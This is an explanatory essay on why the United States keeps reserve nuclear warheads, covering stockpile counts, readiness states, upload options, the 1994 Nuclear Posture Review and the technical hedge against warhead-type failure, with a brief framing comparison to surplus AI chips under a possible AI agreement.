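# Why the United States keeps reserve nuclear warheads, and whether the same reasons apply to stored AI chips

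## Deployed, reserve and retired warheads

The United States has about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, and more than half of them are in storage rather than on missiles or at bomber bases. Official papers call the stored warheads "non-deployed"; most writers call them the reserve, or the hedge. Since 1994, successive administrations have given two main reasons for keeping them. The first is that a whole warhead design might turn out to be faulty and need to be replaced with warheads of another design. Warheads kept for this purpose are called the technical hedge. The second is that relations with Russia, and in later versions of the argument with other powers too, might worsen faster than the United States could build new weapons. Warheads kept so that the force can grow in that case are called the geopolitical hedge.

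An AI accelerator is a chip built for the very large calculations needed to train and run AI models. An international agreement to limit AI could leave states with more of these chips than it allows them to use. They would then have to destroy or store the surplus, much as the United States had to decide what to do with surplus warheads after the Cold War.

### The three legs and their warheads

American strategic weapons, the ones with intercontinental reach, are carried by land-based missiles, submarine missiles or bombers. Each of these is a "leg" of the force and has its own warhead types. A warhead type is one design built in many copies. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's (DoD) 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, uses the term in this sense. In a type's name, W marks a missile warhead and B marks a bomb. A figure after the hyphen marks a later modification, so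 the W76-1 and the W76-2 are two versions of one design. Every current type dates from the 1970s or 1980s and had a planned life of 20 years. Since production of new warheads ended in 1991, the government has refurbished the old ones to keep them in service. Copies of one type share materials, parts and roughly the same age, so they also share weaknesses.

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the legs of the US nuclear triad as they stood in February 2026. Its four authors work at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that regularly publishes estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. On land, the Air Force has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos on the northern plains and keeps another 50 silos empty but usable. Each missile carries one warhead, either a 335-kiloton W78 or a 300-kiloton W87. A kiloton is the explosive force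 of 1,000 tons of TNT.

The Navy has 14 Ohio-class submarines, each with 20 working launch tubes for the Trident II missile. Most of their warheads are 90-kiloton W76-1s. The W88 is five times as powerful and makes up about a fifth of the submarine stock. There are also perhaps 25 W76-2s, a low-yield version of about 8 kilotons.

In the air leg, 46 B-52H and 19 B-2 bombers can carry nuclear weapons. A B-52H can carry up to 20 cruise missiles with W80-1 warheads, and a B-2 can carry up to 16 B61 bombs. The B83-1, a bomb of more than a megaton, is being phased out, though the 2026 budget request still listed it as active. Outside the three legs, the United States also has about 200 B61-12 bombs for fighter aircraft, roughly half of them at bases in Europe.

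### The count in 2026

Kristensen and colleagues put the stockpile in February 2026 at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 were deployed and 1,930 in reserve. About 1,342 more had been retired from the stockpile but were still intact, for a total of about 5,042. The numbers have hardly changed for years. In 2023 the federation estimated that the stockpile held 3,708 warheads, with about 1,770 deployed and 1,938 in reserve, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues left that estimate unchanged in 2024.

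Kristensen and Korda (2026), two of the same analysts, break the total down further in *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The table uses their figures, with the reserve column calculated by subtraction. All figures are approximate.

| Part of the force | Warhead types | Stockpile | Deployed | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | W78, W87 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
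| Submarine missiles | W76, W88 | 1,895 | 970 | 925 |
| Bombers | W80, B61 | 805 | 300 | 505 |
| Fighter aircraft | B61 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 3,700 | 1,770 | 1,930 |

The federation's estimate of the total stockpile is quite reliable. The last figure the government released, 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, was only 40 higher than the federation had estimated. The split between deployed and reserve warheads is less certain, because the United States has published no treaty data on its deployed warheads since May 2023.

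That last treaty figure is also lower than the analysts' count, mostly because the two treat bombers differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the treaty figure as 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers in March 2023, while the analysts count 1,670 deployed strategic warheads. Bombers carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime; their bombs and cruise missiles are stored in bunkers on the base. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, therefore counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The analysts count all 300 or so weapons at the bomber bases as deployed, since crews could load them quickly. Without the forty-odd bombers, the treaty figure falls to about 1,375 warheads, all on missiles, which is close to the analysts' 1,370.

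A retired warhead can look exactly like a reserve warhead and even share a storage site with it. The Kirtland underground complex outside Albuquerque holds reserve weapons for bombers alongside a larger number of retired ones. A retired warhead, however, has left the military stockpile, cannot be used in war plans, and is waiting to be dismantled at the Pantex plant in Texas. Pantex and its sister plants dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but, by the count of Kristensen and colleagues, only 69 in 2023. At the 2023 pace, dismantling the warheads now waiting would take 19 years. Some retired warheads are also a source of parts. Kristensen and Korda think that about 340 W87s may be in long-term storage outside the stockpile, for use in building a new version to replace the W78.

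### Active and inactive warheads

DoD also divides the stockpile by whether a warhead is in working order. Warheads in the active stockpile have all their parts and get regular maintenance. Warheads in the inactive stockpile lack some parts and could not be used as they are. All deployed warheads are active, but so are some reserve warheads.

Inactive warheads differ from active ones in the parts that wear out, which DoD calls limited-life components: tritium containers, neutron generators (which help start the chain reaction) and batteries. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is the most troublesome. A small quantity of the gas inside the warhead boosts the explosion to its intended yield. Half of the tritium decays in about twelve years, so an unserviced warhead gradually loses its boost. Tritium is also scarce and very expensive. When a warhead goes inactive, technicians remove the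 tritium as soon as practical and return it to a national store for warheads that need it now. They may also let the other limited-life components expire without replacing them.

Returning an inactive warhead to service means installing new tritium components, replacing any other expired parts, and sometimes carrying out a refurbishment it missed. It then has to be moved, usually from a depot, to the base that will use it. Deferring this work makes inactive warheads cheaper to keep but slower to return to service. The time needed depends on the supply of parts and on the plants that do the work, and the military sets a deadline for each group of hedge warheads.

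### Hedge warheads, spares and test replacements

Some of the warheads in storage are there to keep the deployed force running. DoD sorts the whole stockpile into six "readiness states", three active and three inactive. "Active ready" warheads are on missiles or available for loading onto aircraft. Hedge warheads can be active or inactive, and in both cases their stated purpose is to manage technological risks in the ready force or to add to it in response to geopolitical developments. DoD therefore has no separate group of warheads for each purpose, and one stored W76-1 can count towards both.

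One class of warheads has a purely technical purpose. DoD calls it the "inactive reserve", which is confusing because the class is much narrower than the reserve as a whole. DoD keeps these warheads as a long-term response to technical failings in refurbishment programmes. They are exempt from refurbishment themselves, presumably because a warhead left in its old condition cannot have a fault that refurbishment introduced.

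Logistics warheads are spares. When inspectors pick a warhead on a land-based missile for testing, a crew replaces it with a logistics warhead, so the missile is out of action only briefly. The depot then reactivates another warhead and sends it to the base as the new spare. Without spares, each inspection or repair would leave a gap in the deployed force until the work was done.

Other stored warheads replace those used up in testing. The government draws 11 warheads at random from each family of related designs and sends them to Pantex for disassembly. Two or three are used in flight tests, with their nuclear material replaced by substitutes or instruments, and the rest supply parts for laboratory work. DoD aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting, within two years, any defect present in at least a tenth of the warheads of one type. The sample is large enough for this if 11 are drawn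 every year. If one warhead in ten has a defect, the chance that none of the 22 drawn over two years has it is 0.9^22, or just under 10 per cent.

Typically, one of these warheads per family each year goes through a destructive test of its nuclear parts and cannot be rebuilt. The others can return to the stockpile if non-nuclear parts are available and the military needs the warheads. With around six families, testing destroys about six warheads a year, or some 180 over three decades. No factory is making replacements, but that loss would be less than a tenth of today's reserve.

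DoD's handbook doesn't give the number of warheads in each class, and Kristensen and colleagues describe all 1,930 stored warheads as a hedge. The true hedge must be smaller, because some of those warheads are spares and test replacements. It will also shrink somewhat, since several hundred of the stored warheads are due to be retired before 2030.

### How upload works

Uploading means putting reserve warheads on missiles or bombers that have room for more. US missiles have a lot of room because the United States met its treaty limits partly by removing warheads from missiles it kept. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. That comes to just over two warheads per missile or bomber, while a Trident missile can carry eight. The treaty did not limit stored warheads.

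In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, Knox (2026) examines the options for each leg of the triad for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants both countries to stay within the old limits. The bomber option is the quickest. Trucks would carry stored bombs and cruise missiles from Kirtland to the bomber bases, and the number of weapons there could rise from 300 to about 780 (805 using the newer estimates) within weeks. The United States could have done this without breaking New START, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

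Loading more warheads onto submarines would take about six months. Their missiles carry four or five warheads on average, and crews would have to fill the empty places as each boat came in from patrol. Knox estimates that this would add about 950 warheads, more than any other single step available.

Adding warheads to the land-based missiles would take several years, mainly because there are too few workers and facilities. Only the missiles that now carry a W78 have room for more, and each could take two. Treaty limits are one reason those places are empty, and the vulnerability of silos is another. Silos can't move and an enemy knows where they are, so a missile with three warheads is a tempting target, because an attacker could destroy all three by using one or two. Knox gives this danger as the reason the United States reduced each missile to one warhead. The Air Force has still kept the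 option of loading more, and it occasionally test-launches a Minuteman III with several unarmed warheads.

Together, these steps would roughly double the deployed strategic force, to about 3,500 warheads, and leave almost nothing in storage. The 240 missiles normally available on submarines can carry 1,920 warheads. About 950 of those places are empty, and about 925 submarine warheads are in reserve to fill them. Land-based missiles have 400 empty places, and 400 W78s are in storage. A full upload in response to worsening relations would therefore use up most of the technical hedge, the warheads meant to replace a faulty type.

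The United States had not uploaded any warheads by the end of 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda, although officials in the Biden administration had hinted at changes to the force. The expiry of New START removed the legal obstacle to uploading. In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, published in October by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Balzer (2026) argued that the Trump administration "would be right to upload warheads".

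## The 1994 decision to lead in reductions and keep a hedge

The United States declared a policy of keeping reserve warheads that it could reload onto missiles and bombers in September 1994, when the Clinton administration finished its Nuclear Posture Review. This was the first of the periodic official reviews of US nuclear policy and forces to carry that name. The United States and Russia then had two treaties on strategic weapons, but neither was in force yet. START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its own counting rules, and START II would lower the limit to between 3,000 and 3,500. Neither treaty required either country to destroy warheads, so the US government had to decide what to do with the ones it would remove from its missiles and bombers.

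### How the review stalled

Les Aspin, Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, announced the review in October 1993 and wanted it to start from first principles. His terms of reference left open whether the objectives or the methods of Cold War deterrence still made sense. The Nautilus Institute's *1994 Nuclear Posture Review* (2001) reconstructs the review, partly from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense, and Major General John Admire of the Joint Staff chaired a five-member steering group. Six working groups of officers and civilian experts under it studied topics from the purpose of nuclear weapons to their safety. They were supposed to finish by late spring, in time for a report to the president in June.

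Strategic Command, formed in 1992 to plan for nuclear war, distrusted Carter from the beginning. It collected background information on him and concluded that he had a negative view of the long-term future of nuclear weapons. On 6 January 1994 Admire wrote to Carter that the services and the senior commanders were worried about how the steering group would approve the working groups' findings. Four days later the two chairmen made matters worse by sending out a joint plan calling for a preliminary draft by mid-February. Bobby Inman, a retired admiral, complained to Admiral Henry Chiles, the head of Strategic Command, that the schedule would "backfill the vacuum with grab-bag thinking". By early summer the working groups had collapsed. One participant, evidently a civilian, said that the military officials "knew the lay of the land, we didn't".

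Janne Nolan interviewed participants for her 1999 book *An Elusive Consensus*. In the introduction, she describes agencies that competed to keep their traditional missions and settled on compromises that mostly confirmed existing policy, because any alternative would have started a fight.

Strategic Command had a preferred force before the 1994 review began. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001) examines six declassified studies and briefings by the command and its predecessor. The earliest, from 1991, proposed a reserve of inactive weapons as a hedge against uncertainty in the Soviet Union. In November 1992 the command briefed the outgoing Bush administration on a "preferred" force. A 1993 study called Sun City then compared nine options, with the preferred force as Option 1. It penalized the others for any capability they lacked relative to Option 1, which made Option 1 almost certain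 to score best. Kristensen thinks Sun City largely determined the outcome of the 1994 review, though the command had called fewer than 18 missile submarines "undesirable" and the review settled on 14.

### The advisory group's paper

With the working groups gone, Chiles ordered a paper from his Strategic Advisory Group, which delivered the six-page "Nuclear Forces; Post 1994" on 12 July. A Nukestrat web page of the same name quotes the paper's main passages.

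In the paper, the case for a hedge is that the government in charge of the former Soviet Union's strike forces could change far more quickly than those forces could be cut. They were still largely intact, and cutting them under the START treaties would take about a decade, so US strategy had to guard against a hostile government taking them over, even if the present one was friendly. The United States should therefore keep enough nuclear forces to match Russia's, and keep them ready enough to respond at "the rapid pace at which adverse political change could take place".

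The first requirement tied American forces to the size of Russia's forces, so a smaller Russian arsenal would have lowered it, but better relations alone would not have. The second favoured finished warheads over plans to build new ones, because the United States had stopped producing warheads and could quickly field only those it already had.

The advisory group also opposed further unilateral cuts. It argued that national security should not depend on "piecemeal nuclear reduction in unrelated increments", made to save money or because the country felt it needed less than before. It held that unilateral cuts below the START limits would not encourage Russia to negotiate. That was an odd claim, since President George H. W. Bush had used unilateral cuts to revive arms control less than three years earlier. The group also wanted to leave other countries unsure whether the United States would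 answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons.

General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that he appreciated the group's "perspective on hedging against future uncertainty". Chiles later told the group that its paper had been "particularly effective" in preparing the review. These letters of thanks are weak evidence that the paper had influence, and the idea of a hedge was already at least three years old. But the paper made the case for a hedge in six pages when the working groups had nothing to offer, and according to Nukestrat, much of it appears in the final decision.

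### What "lead" and "hedge" meant

Clinton approved the review's recommendations on 18 September 1994, and William Perry, Aspin's successor, announced them four days later. No final report ever appeared. The official record consists of a press release, slides, transcripts of briefings and testimony, and a ten-page chapter in the Department of Defense's (1995) annual report to the president and Congress. The department summed up the policy there as "lead but hedge", a phrase that reappeared in an official paper in 2008.

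Leading meant setting an example for other nuclear powers, above all Russia. The United States would give up two of its five kinds of shorter-range nuclear force, the bombs on aircraft carriers and the cruise missiles on surface ships. It would keep fewer submarines and bombers than it had planned, build no new types of nuclear weapon, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and work for a treaty banning them. It would also fit coded locks to all its nuclear weapons by 1997, including, for the first time, those on submarines.

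The United States committed to lead in reductions, but the annual report states that the review "did not change the total number of warheads" the country planned to keep under START II. Further negotiated cuts could be considered once that treaty had been ratified.

The Department of Defense called for "an affordable hedge", which meant keeping the ability to deploy more warheads than START II allowed. The planned missiles and bombers could carry the extra warheads if "major geostrategic changes" required it. Officials called such a build-up "reconstitution". The annual report didn't specify which changes would count as major or who would decide that they had happened.

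*Summaries of the 1994, 2001, and 2010 Nuclear Posture Reviews* (Guthe, 2016) draws on testimony by John Deutch, Perry's deputy, to divide the hedge into three components. The first was the industry that makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The second was the missiles, submarines and bombers, which the government would keep in the near term where it could. In describing the hedge, the department stressed the third component, a stockpile large enough to load extra warheads onto all three legs of the triad.

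Such a stockpile also needed fresh tritium, and the United States had not yet chosen a new source. The annual report warned that an upload hedge would require the government to choose one sooner.

### The planned force and its reserve

The review considered forces ranging from one with more missiles and bombers than already planned to one with no land-based missiles and only ten submarines. It chose one close to the existing plan. The submarine fleet would fall from 18 to 14, all carrying the newer Trident II missile, and the B-52 fleet from 94 to 66. The 20 B-2 bombers would stay, while the B-1 would carry only conventional weapons. Each Minuteman III would go from three warheads to one, because START II banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

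The annual report gave no figure for the reserve. The best estimate from the time comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that also tracked nuclear arsenals. It published its figures on the day of Perry's announcement in a press release titled *Clinton Buys Pentagon's "Cold War Lite" Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Natural Resources Defense Council, 1994). The table combines the official plan for 2003 with the council's warhead counts.

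| Leg | Planned force | Deployed warheads | Reserve for upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 450 or 500 Minuteman III | 450 or 500 | 700 to 1,000 |
| Submarine missiles | 336 Trident II on 14 submarines | 1,680 | 1,000 |
| Bombers | 66 B-52H, 20 B-2 | about 1,350 | 1,500 |
| Total | | about 3,500 | 3,200 to 3,500 |

The estimate for land-based missiles is a range because the council gave 700 in its text and 1,000 in its table. The higher figure is the number of empty places, since 500 Minutemen with two free places each could carry 1,000 more warheads. Likewise, 336 Tridents carrying five warheads each, with room for eight, could carry 1,008 more. These estimates therefore show how many more warheads the planned missiles could carry, which may not be how many the government meant to keep. The bomber figure includes weapons for the B-1, so using all of them would have meant returning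 that aircraft to a nuclear role.

Even with those doubts, the reserve would have been about as large as the deployed strategic force and nearly twice the size of today's entire reserve. The council expected a stockpile of about 8,500 warheads in 2003, including shorter-range weapons and spares. Kristensen similarly wrote seven years later that, by the time both sides had carried out START II, the United States would have enough warheads in inactive storage to return quickly to START I levels.

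### Russia and the question of failing warheads

In 1994 officials said they were keeping the reserve because of Russia. "We want to hedge against a reversal of reform in Russia," Perry told reporters on 22 September (William Arkin, *Agnosticism When Real Values Are Needed*, 1994). His written statement, the Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994), said that START I was not in force, START II was not ratified, and nobody knew where the political and economic upheaval in the former Soviet Union would lead. It therefore called deeper cuts "imprudent at this time" and said the department had taken steps to make sure it could reconstitute its forces during the decade if it needed to.

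Deutch testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee the same day. According to Guthe, Deutch said changed circumstances since the Cold War had brought a "significant reduction" in the number of targets. This made a large reserve hard to justify by existing needs, so officials cited possible future dangers instead. Guthe lists four dangers the hedge was meant to cover: a reversal of Russian reforms (which officials thought unlikely), a hostile authoritarian government in Moscow, an end to progress in arms control, and a Russian nuclear build-up.

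The Department of Defense also warned in its annual report that if "arch-conservatives" took over the Russian government, they could restore the strategic nuclear threat "literally overnight". It did not consider Russia's intentions hostile, but it focused on Russia because only Russia's arsenal could threaten the survival of America's nuclear forces. The department said the spare room on the Trident missiles was there in case START II failed or the world changed unexpectedly.

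In the annual report, the possibility of a faulty warhead is a reason to keep submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, not a reason to keep the hedge. A technical failure of "a delivery platform or warhead" could disable one of these three legs, and guarding against that was "a primary reason to retain a triad". The bombers would be the backup if either the submarine missiles or the land-based missiles failed. One reason given for putting the Trident II on four older submarines was that ageing might otherwise cripple the missiles carrying 40 per cent of submarine warheads. The Department of Energy was to develop better ways of inspecting warheads and to show that it could remake existing types without underground tests.

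Both kinds of hedge were official policy in 1994, but the department linked reserve warheads only to the political one. It relied on the three legs of the nuclear triad and capable laboratories to guard against technical failure. Stored warheads could still have replaced faulty ones, and classified plans may have included more than the public documents did, but neither Perry's statement nor the annual report presents the reserve as insurance against a defective warhead type. Later administrations gave it that purpose and also changed how they described the danger from Russia.

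Chiles used broader wording before the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 1995, when he spoke of a hedge against "unwelcome political or strategic developments" (Chiles 1995, *Managing a Stable Strategic Drawdown*). He too was talking about threats from other countries. He raised the reliability of ageing warheads separately, as a matter of maintaining skills and the supply of parts that wear out.

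### The objection that the reserve could undo START II

The Natural Resources Defense Council accused the administration of keeping the warheads "on ice for treaty breakout". Breakout is a fast move from keeping an agreement to exceeding its limits. The council argued that the United States would store what it needed to rebuild the forces that START II was supposed to reduce. Meanwhile, the United States was paying for the destruction of Russian weapons through a programme of aid to the former Soviet republics. The council thought this one-sidedness partly explained why Russia had shown little enthusiasm for the programme.

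It also argued that the administration had drawn the wrong conclusion from its fear that an aggressive nationalist might come to power in Moscow and take control of tens of thousands of warheads. The sensible response, it said, was to speed up their destruction so that he would inherit as few as possible. The council proposed two ways to do this, both of which it said would cost less than the hedge. The United States could make its START II cuts at once and irreversibly, without waiting for Russia, or it could negotiate an addition to the treaty under which both sides would dismantle their reserve and retired warheads and verify that the other had done so.

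Arkin, a consultant to the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that the cuts were large enough to balance the hedge. The earlier plan had 18 submarines with four warheads on each missile, or 1,728 warheads. The new one had 14 submarines with five on each missile, or 1,680. He pointed out that retiring 50 Minuteman missiles would supply spare parts for the other 450. He thought only the joint statement that Clinton and Yeltsin issued at the end of September had described the changes honestly. The statement, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), calls them "unilateral adjustments".

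The reserve was meant to let the United States rebuild its force, and the administration did not deny that it could. Deutch told reporters that the country had to be able to return to "a more robust nuclear posture", and that it would not be prudent to commit to going below START II levels yet. Chiles added that the United States had no new missiles or warheads in development, so anything it destroyed would be hard to replace and it should not be "hasty in taking irreversible steps". The annual report said that other countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons because of their neighbours or for prestige, and rejected the idea that a larger American arsenal would encourage them.

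These are good reasons for the United States to want its own cuts to be reversible, but they don't address the fact that Russia could make its cuts reversible too. The council's proposal for immediate cuts also had a weakness, since destroying American warheads would shrink the arsenal a Russian nationalist might inherit only if Russia destroyed warheads too. The underlying disagreement between the two sides was about whether Russia would. The advisory group thought unilateral cuts would not even get Russia to negotiate. Bush's unilateral cuts in 1991 and 1992 are evidence against that view, because in Kristensen's judgement they broke a deadlock in arms control. A verified agreement to dismantle warheads would have avoided the problem, but Russia had not yet ratified even START II.

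The council's warning about the reserve proved fairly accurate. Kristensen wrote in 2001 that the hedge had allowed Russia to keep thousands of extra warheads too, and had created a "shadow-arsenal" on both sides that arms control planners were struggling to identify and control. Russia might have kept its extra warheads anyway, since neither treaty required it to destroy any. But by 1996 Strategic Command itself was worried about stored warheads. In a white paper that year, it listed eliminating American and Russian non-deployed warheads among its aims for the next treaty, and said warheads left over from earlier cuts should be dealt with before the two countries agreed to further cuts. It still treated the hedge as a principle of arms control, and took it to mean keeping as many existing missiles, submarines and bombers as possible.

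START II remained in doubt for the rest of the decade. In April 1999 the Pentagon was still telling a Senate subcommittee what force it would deploy if Russia did not ratify the treaty (*Statement of the Honorable Edward L. Warner, III*, 1999).

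## Insurance against the failure of a warhead type

By 2008 the US government was describing its reserve as insurance against faulty designs as well as against Russia. *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2008), a paper by the Departments of Defense and Energy, lists "technical failure of a warhead type" first among the reasons for keeping the reserve. In 2013 the Obama administration made it a planning rule that the military store enough warheads to cover the failure "of any single weapon type or delivery system at a time", in the words of a report to Congress quoted in Miles's *Implementing the Hedge Strategy in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2019).

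### What the technical hedge covers

If one warhead fails because a seal leaks or a battery dies, a spare of the same type at the missile base can replace it. But a fault in the design or the materials can affect the spares too. If the explosive in one warhead is decomposing with age, it is probably decomposing in every warhead of that type, including the stored ones. A technical hedge therefore has to consist of warheads of another type that fit missiles or aircraft the United States already has.

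The one exception is a fault that a refurbishment introduced, which the small "inactive reserve" of unrefurbished warheads covers.

The argument for a technical hedge has four premises:

1. A whole warhead type can fail.
2. The warheads still deployed could not make up for the loss.
3. Repairing the type, or building new warheads, would take too long.
4. A sound warhead of another type is in storage and fits where it is needed.

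The United States doesn't need the hedge if any of the first three is false. If only the fourth is false, it needs a hedge but doesn't have one.

### Faults in whole warhead types

In 1987 six members of Congress asked the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two that design American nuclear weapons, whether past faults showed that the country had to keep testing. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) answered yes in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. The three worked at Livermore and wanted testing to continue, so they had a reason to stress the faults. They also published many of the details for the first time. A third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem, and nuclear tests had revealed the problem in three quarters of those cases.

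The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, had the most serious fault. When a moratorium stopped nuclear tests in 1958, its designers had not yet made it safe against an accidental detonation of its explosive, so they added a mechanical safety device. The device corroded, and in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, it would not finish arming the weapon. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was rising as the warheads aged. Engineers found no good way to repair the device, so the laboratory replaced the warhead's primary, the fission bomb that sets off the larger thermonuclear stage. Miller and colleagues don't say how many W47s were affected or how long the replacement took.

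The W68, on the later Poseidon submarine missile, had an explosive that decomposed and damaged the detonators. Inspectors found this in routine checks, and Livermore judged that the stored and deployed W68s would eventually stop working. The government rebuilt every one with a more stable explosive. Some suppliers of the original materials had gone out of business, so it changed other parts too. When Livermore tested a rebuilt warhead under extreme conditions, the yield was lower than expected, though still acceptable. The laboratory had not explained the shortfall by 1987.

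In 1959 two accidents with the explosive planned for the W52, an army missile warhead, killed six people at Los Alamos, one of the two US design laboratories. Los Alamos switched to a safer explosive during the moratorium on nuclear testing and was confident enough in its calculations to let the warhead enter the stockpile in April 1962 without a nuclear test. When the laboratory later tested one, the yield was too low for military use. A new design passed its test within three months.

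A warhead type can also become unavailable because it is too dangerous to handle. During the moratorium, scientists realized that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion in the B28 bomb. The Air Force suspended its B28 missions in Europe at a time of high international tension, until the laboratories found a safer design among those they had already tested.

Some faults affected more than one warhead type. Seven designs, six from Los Alamos and one from Livermore, were unexpectedly sensitive to radioactive ageing. Aged copies of two of them, the W45 and the B43, gave only half their expected yield. The government fixed the problem mostly by changing maintenance and didn't have to replace the warheads. By 1987, Miller and colleagues thought such a shared fault was much less likely, but they warned that modern designs had explosives, detonators and security features in common, and that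 one fault could still affect a large part of the stockpile.

This record establishes the first premise, but for fewer types than the laboratory's total suggests. Many of the problems concerned accident safety, performance in extreme cold, or a yield that was lower than intended but still very large. Three types, the W47, the W52 and the W68, clearly did not work or would soon have stopped working. Two of those faults came from design work that the moratorium had cut short, and all three types left the stockpile long ago. Of the types in service today, only the B61 and the W80 appear on Livermore's list. The W80's primary gave a small fraction of its expected yield in a test at low temperature, but Los Alamos corrected the design before the warhead entered the stockpile.

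The same members of Congress had asked that Ray Kidder, a Livermore scientist, do a study separately from Miller's team. His report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), covered the 14 troubled designs that opponents of a test ban usually cited. Kidder concluded that high confidence in the existing stockpile was justified and that the country could trust rebuilt warheads without testing them.

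### Surveillance and yearly certification

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Since then, the laboratories have had to assess, without detonating any warheads, whether these single-use devices would work.

Checks for defects begin with a yearly sample of 11 warheads from each family. When the stockpile contained nine warhead systems, Sandia Lab News put the total at about 100 weapons a year. The sample is more than large enough to catch a fault shared by a whole family, because the first warhead technicians open would have it. If half the warheads in a family have a defect, the chance that 11 random draws all miss it is about one in 2,000. A defect in a tenth of them will probably be caught within two years.

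It is less certain that anyone would recognize the fault. Technicians can see corrosion and decomposed explosive when they take a warhead apart, and they can test batteries, fuses and detonators, but they can't test the nuclear explosion. Johnson, Keller and colleagues report in *Stockpile surveillance*, a history by the weapons laboratories, that problems have turned up in both nuclear and non-nuclear parts, and that underground tests were one way of finding them. The W80 had shown no sign of trouble in extensive non-nuclear tests, some of them in the cold.

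Scientists try to narrow that gap by studying the early stages of an explosion. In some experiments, conventional explosives crush a harmless metal copy of a warhead part while X-ray machines photograph it. Others use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. A chapter of federal law on the stockpile, *Chapter 602*, names the main facilities, which include the giant laser at Livermore and the Z Machine at Sandia. The laboratories check their computer models against the results and data from the old nuclear tests.

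Each type then gets a margin and an uncertainty. The margin is how far its expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, for example how far the primary's yield exceeds what it takes to ignite the second stage. The uncertainty is how far off that estimate could be. A warhead is trustworthy as long as the margin is comfortably larger than the uncertainty. Ageing can reduce the margin. Changing parts may increase the uncertainty even if the margin stays the same, because the old test data came from a slightly different warhead.

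Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command report on whether the warheads are safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a return to nuclear testing. Their reports go to the president through the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. This certification relies on expert judgement and always comes with conditions, such as replacing short-lived parts on schedule.

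### Plutonium ageing

The pit, the plutonium core of the primary, is the part the United States would find hardest to replace. Radioactive decay damages the plutonium from within, as fast in stored warheads as in deployed ones.

Congress commissioned the newest assessment, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), from JASON, a group of independent scientists who have long advised the government. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile showed no loss of the properties that matter in a weapon, partly because the metal repairs some of its own damage. After 2010, some effects of ageing began to appear. In 2021 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a ten-year research plan. Halfway through it, JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not call present performance into question.

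JASON did not give a new lifetime estimate as a number of years. It expects updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon by 2030, and it warned against relying on statistical analyses of old data collected for other purposes. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, compares the finding with two of JASON's earlier ones. In 2006 JASON put the minimum lifetime of most primaries at more than 100 years. In 2019, in a two-page letter, it urged the government to restart pit production "expeditiously". The Departments of Defense and Energy had meanwhile settled on a lifetime of 85 to 100 years, depending on the type.

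The W76, the oldest type in service, entered the stockpile in 1978, so its first pits are about 48 years old, little more than half the lower estimate of minimum pit lifetime. In its 2020 handbook, DoD tentatively scheduled the first replacement of nuclear components at ages between 45 and 75 years, well before the estimated minimum lifetime ends.

Dylan Spaulding, who wrote a report on pit production for the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the new study supports his view that ageing is not yet a reason to replace the pits (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production*). The findings support him on the plutonium's present condition, but JASON recommended building the capacity to make pits in case a problem appears later.

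The technical hedge is most useful when a warhead type fails without warning. Plutonium ages slowly, and scientists are measuring the change, which gives years of warning. Plutonium also ages in every warhead type, so a different type helps only if it can degrade more before it fails.

### How likely a sudden failure is

Kristensen raised the sharpest doubt about the first premise in *Falling Short of Prague* (2013). He wrote that the threat of a sudden failure across much of the stockpile "seems to have declined significantly" after two decades of successful certification without explosive tests, and with much better surveillance. He thought only the government's own plan to build new combinations of old nuclear parts or heavily modify existing warheads was likely to reduce confidence.

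In the 2008 paper, the two departments reported that the directors of the weapons laboratories worried they might not be able to vouch for the old warheads indefinitely without nuclear tests. Each refurbishment moves a warhead a little further from the design that the laboratories tested, and the accumulated changes "might inadvertently undermine reliability and performance". The old designs have narrow margins, some of their materials are hazardous, and the skills needed to make them are disappearing. The departments were also asking Congress to pay for a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the laboratories meant to certify without a test, but the United States never built it.

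Both sides thus regarded change as the main danger. Kristensen advised changing as little as possible. The laboratories said that some change was unavoidable, because parts wear out and suppliers close, and they preferred to make one large change, to a design with wider margins. This was somewhat at odds with their concern about change, since a new, untested design would differ more from the warheads that had been tested than a refurbished one would.

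The W76 refurbishment supports Kristensen's argument. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the programme that turned the W76-0 into the W76-1 extended the warhead's service life from 20 to 60 years. Like other life-extension programmes, it reused the nuclear components, so most of the new parts were ones that engineers can test to destruction. The drift that worried the directors therefore mattered less than it would have in the nuclear components.

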